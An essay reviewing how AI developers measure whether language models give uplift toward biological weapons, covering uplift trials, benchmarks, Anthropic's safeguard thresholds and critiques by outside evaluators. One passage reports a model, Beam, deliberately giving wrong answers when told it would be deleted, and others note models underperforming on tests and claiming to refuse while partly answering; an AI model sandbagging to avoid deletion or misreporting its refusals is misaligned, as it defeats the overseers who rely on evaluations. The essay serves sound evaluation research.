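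On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had completed all three days. Completing the steps did not guarantee the right product. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without it. Experts helped participants who were stuck, so these figures don't show how many would have succeeded without that help.

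The invented equipment details that confused volunteers came from an earlier version of the study, in which people talked to a model by voice and video. The model repeatedly told them to press a red button that didn't exist. Switching to o1 through text seemed to solve this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The Los Alamos team argues that such studies should focus on how people use AI and where they go wrong, rather than on statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, and the later analysis of Active Site's notebooks shows how much such detail can add. But developers can't learn from a description of mistakes how much a model raises the chance of success. They still need to compare enough people to measure that.

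The team also recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most people complete anyway leaves little room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. A task that people rarely complete without AI and often complete with it would be the most informative, but researchers can't identify it in advance. The choice of task matters less when researchers measure progress through the steps, as both studies did.

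### Newer models and more experienced people

No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models or tested whether AI helps experienced scientists with laboratory work. Active Site has committed to repeating its study and thinks the method could be extended to other groups, such as doctoral students. Experienced people might gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and notice bad advice, or they might gain less because they already know much of the information a model would provide.

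Trials with experts would also be harder to run. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success in original research is difficult to define. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and finding people who could run it was harder than funding it. A team of four worked on it for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. The post proposes a trial every six months, partly to check what benchmark scores mean.

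After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They predicted this before SecureBio and RAND showed how many people had worked from a faulty plan, and 7% now looks rather low. Even so, a rise from 5% to 10% would be hard to detect in another trial of the same size.

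Benchmarks are moving closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks. The tasks use raw experimental data because figures selected for papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. A good score would be better evidence that a model can interpret a failed experiment, but not that a novice could carry out the correction.

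## Claude Opus 4 and later releases: how developers use the scores

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before releasing it, and a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes far longer than they usually have. In May 2025, shortly before that trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier Claude model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them.

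Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, tied a model's protections to capability thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the policy required stronger protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below. Anthropic could not determine that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, but it could for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, which kept the existing protections.

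Under this rule, an inconclusive test counts in favour of more protection. Anthropic therefore only had to show that it was unsure whether Opus 4 was dangerous, which takes much less evidence than showing that the model was dangerous.

The new protections included software that blocks a narrow range of harmful content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic designed them to prevent extended help with a whole weapons project, not to block single, commonly available facts.

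### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low enough score on a rule-out test shows that a model lacks a capability. A rule-in test is harder, usually involves human participants, and can show that a model has the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. The table lists the main ones for the ASL-3 threshold.

| Test | What it involves | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
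|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge | recall questions | expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| VCT | written laboratory problems | 22.1% | above, like the previous model |
| LAB-Bench (four parts) | written laboratory problems | human level on all four | three of four |
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | multi-step work with tools | under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Planning trial | people with and without the model | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
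| Expert red-teaming | three days of conversations | none fixed | more risk in some areas, with critical errors |

Opus 4's scores on the knowledge questions, VCT and LAB-Bench don't explain why Anthropic gave it stricter protections. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did slightly better on the knowledge questions, with 18 of 33, and had already passed the VCT threshold, yet Anthropic released it under the ordinary protections. Anthropic also considers the knowledge scores unreliable because people graded the answers. On LAB-Bench, Opus 4 read figures much less accurately than people did, so by the stated rule it had not reached the threshold.

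Anthropic says Opus 4 needed different treatment from Sonnet 4 because it had stronger results on the virology tasks, more concerning red-teaming sessions and better use of tools. Anthropic doesn't give each test a numerical weight, and it didn't apply the thresholds mechanically. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks. Those scores were too high to show on their own that the model was below the threshold, but Anthropic judged from all the evidence that it was.

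Each of these virology scores is a model's best result from five attempts. This is a cautious choice because it may overstate how much the model would help someone without expertise, who may not know which attempt is right. For that reason, Anthropic preferred the average score of 0.45 to the best-of-30 score of 0.81 on a separate test of creative biology. A model's apparent capability can therefore depend heavily on which summary of its attempts the developer compares with the threshold.

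The planning trial was the only test that measured uplift. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the model out. That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic reports margins of 13 points on the averages for the control and Opus 4 groups but doesn't say what the margins represent. Even if they describe the spread between individuals, which would make the averages fairly precise, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6. Sonnet 4's would run from about 1.2 to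 2.5, entirely below the limit.

Few developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier models. Anthropic's own testing was also narrow, because it left chemical and nuclear tests to government partners.

### Epoch AI's critique

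In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and all except VCT were largely saturated.

Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, probably because it was designed for work on unlearning. In LAB-Bench, models have to find errors inserted into published protocols, but those errors may not resemble real ones, and a person could look up the correct protocol. VCT's questions cover problems that virologists have met in practice. These are good reasons to prefer VCT, but they concern the content of the questions and don't show whether the scores predict what a user can do.

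The tests that developers design themselves could be more relevant, but outsiders know little about them. Epoch AI uses Anthropic's planning trial as an example. The control group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5× would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic doesn't say in the system card whether scores above 100% are possible. If they aren't, no result could have reached the upper threshold, and the trial could only have ruled the capability out. The 2.8× limit corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above what the Opus 4 group scored.

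Some secrecy is reasonable, but publishing the range of possible scores would pose little risk. Developers also have a commercial reason to test lightly or report little, so Epoch AI would trust outside evaluators more. Each company runs its private tests on its own models, so nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

Epoch AI concludes that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. It still finds Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests don't rule the possibility out either. These conclusions are compatible only because Anthropic's standard was to add protections unless it could rule the danger out. A company that adds protections only after a danger has been demonstrated could use the same weak evidence to justify releasing a model without them.

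### Are the tests aimed at the right danger?

A more basic objection is that the tests aren't based on a good account of how an attack would happen. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that anyone who claims a model increases biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and they find that existing work falls short on both. Getting information is usually an early step, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to cause harm. The studies they reviewed didn't show that better information leads to success in those later steps.

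In one of four early studies of language models, small groups of students used chatbots to explore a planned attack. The study reported that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using the internet. RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 trials each included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to tell whether it was significant.

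Peppin and colleagues conclude from the trials that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but the trials were too small to support so firm a conclusion. They make a stronger case for studying the whole chain, and Anthropic partly concedes the point in its own documents. The threat model in the Opus 4 card is a determined person with basic training who needs help through many difficult steps. But Anthropic writes that it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model, which the card doesn't include.

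Peppin and colleagues also recommend focusing on models built or tuned for biology instead of all general models. Comparisons of medical models with their base models give little support for this as a rule about language models. Peppin and colleagues cite Jeong and colleagues to show that it is difficult to get general models to outperform specialised ones, but Jeong and colleagues found that specialised models seldom beat the general models they came from. The recommendation makes more sense for tools that design proteins or predict their structure, which do things a general chatbot can't do alone.

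Peppin and colleagues say they don't dismiss future risks, so they disagree with test developers mainly about what to do before better evidence arrives. SecureBio's essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* (2026) answers that benchmarks are the best evidence available at a reasonable price. It ranks them above theoretical arguments and below real-world trials, much as drug developers rank test-tube studies below clinical trials. Benchmarks usually cost far less to develop than a trial large enough to be useful, and developers can rerun them on every new model.

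SecureBio makes such tests, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is frank about their weaknesses in the essay. For example, a model's practical usefulness may jump when it becomes reliable enough for real work, as happened with coding agents, even if its benchmark scores rise smoothly. Developers may also start to suppress scores that trigger costly safeguards. The tests are cheap and repeatable, but this doesn't answer Peppin and colleagues' objection, because such a test can still measure the wrong thing. SecureBio's better argument is that a low score can rule a capability out.

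### When a low score rules something out

Whether a low score is reassuring depends on how often dangerous and harmless models would get one. Call a score above the threshold a pass, and a model dangerous if it could substantially help someone cause harm. A test result changes the odds of danger according to

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if dangerous) / (chance of the result if not)

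The table uses invented numbers. The last two columns assume that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test.

| Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A fail multiplies the odds by | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.06 | 35% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
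| 71% | 20% | 3.55 | 0.36 | 28% | 3.9% |

The first row is the test SecureBio has in mind. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to below 1%, but a model that passes is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The same benchmark can therefore be good evidence of safety but only moderate evidence of danger.

The test in the second row is close to saturation. Nearly every model passes, so a pass barely changes the odds. A fail still halves them, but under these assumptions fewer than 10% of all models would fail, compared with about 73% on the first test. VCT is in roughly this position for leading models, all of which now score well above Anthropic's threshold of 22.1%.

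The third row shows the results of the first test when the testing is flawed. A quarter of the dangerous models that should have passed now fail, either because the testers didn't draw out their best performance or because the models deliberately underperformed. The chance that a model is dangerous despite failing rises from 0.7% in the first row to 3.9%, which might be too high even where 0.7% would have been acceptable. SecureBio warns that standard testing usually finds only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that a mistaken all-clear does far more harm than a false alarm.

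At least one language model has deliberately underperformed on a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which Reflection told its model, Beam, that it would be deleted if it showed advanced knowledge. Beam gave enough deliberately wrong answers for Reflection to measure how well another model could detect them, and detection was highly accurate. This result is encouraging for Beam, but it comes from a situation that Reflection set up to provoke the behaviour.

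Running several benchmarks helps less than one might expect from the formula. Failing two independent tests like the one in the first row would multiply the odds by 0.06 twice. But if the same poor prompt or the same reluctance to answer caused both failures, the second adds almost no evidence. A low benchmark score plus a failed attempt by experts to get help from the model would be better evidence than two low benchmark scores.

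### Looking for scores that track uplift

Nobody knows the real percentages for a table like this, because there is no independent list of dangerous and harmless models. SecureBio proposes using trials to find out which scores matter. It calls such scores "correlates of uplift", after the "correlates of protection" that vaccine researchers use, such as antibody levels, to estimate whether a vaccine will work. If a benchmark reliably tracked the results of laboratory trials, developers could use it on new models between trials.

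SecureBio suggests starting with records of how participants used the models. If a model failed to help participants avoid a common mistake, researchers could write a benchmark question about that mistake and test whether newer models answer correctly. The later analysis of Active Site's cloning task used a similar approach. This kind of analysis can identify particular errors that newer models no longer make, but not how many more people would have succeeded without those errors.

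Establishing a numerical correlate would need much more data, because one could easily appear by accident, as Anthropic's results from tests with experts show. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 produced uplifts of 1.32×, 1.82× and 1.97× in trials of virology planning, and they scored 0.41, 0.45 and 0.52 on the creative biology test. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but so would almost any test on which newer models do better, including a test of mathematics. Showing that biology scores are specifically linked to uplift would require models whose biology and general ability differ, and enough trials to compare them.

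### Expert trials at Anthropic

The trials of Opus 4.5 and its predecessors concerned a higher threshold, which covers help for people who already have expertise. Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology and counted critical failures, mistakes that would probably make the protocol unworkable. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered two results, either of which would be an important sign of growing capability: an uplift above 2×, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

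Opus 4.5 fell just short of both thresholds, with a ratio of 1.97× and 5.8 failures. Its users averaged 0.668, which implies about 0.339 for the control group, so a user average one percentage point higher would have crossed the first threshold. Participants also had four days instead of the two allowed in the Opus 4 trial, which raised the control group's score. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but the time limit may have changed the ratio by more than the gap between the ratio and the threshold.

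Registering thresholds in advance is good practice because it stops a company from choosing them to suit the result, but it doesn't make a difference between 1.97 and 2.00 meaningful. Anthropic called its thresholds highly conservative and said it might revise them, since a written protocol may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-3, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

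Other tests had also become less useful for ruling out this higher threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.52 on the creative biology test, while biologists with doctorates scored 0.14 on part of it. The model also outscored human experts on routine analysis of genetic data. Anthropic had never found a way to determine which creative biology score would be worrying. It observed that when each model improves only slightly on the last, a model can cross an important threshold unnoticed. Any rule that only compares a model with its predecessor has this weakness.

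By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it had changed its framework to put less emphasis on whether each test rules a capability in or out, and more on an overall judgement of risk. The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can significantly help produce new ones with far worse consequences than past catastrophes. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged the model below CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning.

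Experts using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. The average with the earlier Opus 4.6 was 6.6, higher than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that these averages vary by about a point for reasons unrelated to the model. A wiki page on *Claude Mythos Preview* gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet. If the marking scheme still had 18 possible failures, 4.3 is below the threshold of 4.5 that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5.

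However, no participant produced a complete protocol. If each of 18 possible failures occurred independently at the average rate, a participant in a group averaging 4.3 failures would avoid all of them less than 1% of the time. Mistakes cluster in the weaker plans, so the chance is probably higher, but success can still be rare even after the average number of mistakes falls sharply. Developers would learn more from the whole distribution of results than from the average, because one person with a workable plan matters more than many people whose plans improve slightly but still fail.

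### Judgement in the 2026 releases

Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company can't use them to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it therefore relies more on noisy trends and subjective user reports. Whether a model has passed CB-1 has also become less important in practice, because once the safeguards are in place, a higher score doesn't change what the company has to do unless it raises the possibility of CB-2.

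In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. The judgement affected ordinary users of Claude Fable 5, the general-access model released with Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions caused the system to switch to the weaker Opus 4.8.

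For less capable models, Anthropic can make a simpler argument by comparing them with a model it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5. Benchmarks suit this argument because they only have to show that the new model is no stronger than the assessed one, which doesn't require knowing what a given score means in the real world. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over, and the argument only holds if the new model's overall ability doesn't hide an unusual strength in biology.

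An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge its human trials and commission independent risk assessments. It found that the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026. If Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models without updating the tests, each decision will depend more on the company's own judgement.

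Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week in April 2026 to test two preliminary versions with the filters for biological content switched off. GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every expert on VCT, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the preliminary versions. They found that the models usually withheld practical detail, which would probably limit how much they would help novices, but that their high-level advice might still be useful to experienced people.

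SecureBio based its conclusion about expert users mainly on those conversations, not on a benchmark percentage. The team did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user. It also found that the model sometimes said it was refusing but then gave a partly correct answer. Scoring every stated refusal as zero would understate what the user received, and excluding those answers would leave too few responses to analyse on some tasks.

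In 2024, OpenAI had a simpler reason for discounting its results. According to Peppin and colleagues, it reported that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but that non-experts would still lack the necessary hands-on skills. At the time, no sizeable laboratory trial had tested that argument. Active Site's results now give it some support for models from mid-2025, but not for the much stronger ones that OpenAI and others have released since.

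### Beam and the choice of comparison

Few developers are as explicit about what a score leaves out as Reflection is in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which has a section on interpretation and limitations for each test. The report notes that scores on the test of general molecular biology don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments, and that the VCT results apply only to the questions without images.

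A developer's final risk rating depends less on the scores than on what the developer compares the model with. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as Limited, meaning no material change relative to comparable open models, which anyone can download. Beam scored highest on HPCT, the test about pathogens of particular concern, but this didn't affect the rating because several rivals scored within a point of it. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a model that Reflection rates as Limited could still be worrying by Anthropic's standard.

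Both comparisons are useful. Withholding Beam would achieve little if people could download an equally capable model elsewhere. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rivals, a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk without any single release counting as a material increase. Open releases are also hard to reverse, and a company can't add a filter to copies that people already run themselves.

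Reflection concludes too confidently from its small planning trial that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't establish that.

Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Reflection's report treats as reassuring evidence of limited capability. But the test immediately took the most probable answer letter, so Beam, which was built for reasoning, could not reason before answering. GPT-4 scored 64.7% in 2024 by a similar method, and it would be surprising if Beam really had less chemistry knowledge. Because the elicitation was weak, the low score could be much less informative than it looks.

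### Reporting the evidence

Readers can catch such problems only if developers describe their methods. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what a report on chemical and biological benchmarks should contain. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to develop it. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's performance, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

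Several of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria apply directly to rule-out arguments. Developers should state in the report which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they settled this before testing. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they should show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

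The Opus 4 card does well on some of STREAM's criteria. Anthropic gives a threshold for most tests and admits that human grading made one of them unreliable. STREAM covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on human trials, which by 2026 had become some of the most important evidence in Anthropic's decisions. If the same criteria applied to the planning trial, the card would do less well there, because readers can't tell what the margins mean or whether the upper threshold was attainable.

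STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could receive a high mark for fully describing a poor benchmark. Good reporting still makes poor testing easier to find. Reflection's account of its chemistry test shows that Beam had no chance to reason. If Reflection had published only the score of 62.4%, readers would have had no grounds to doubt it.
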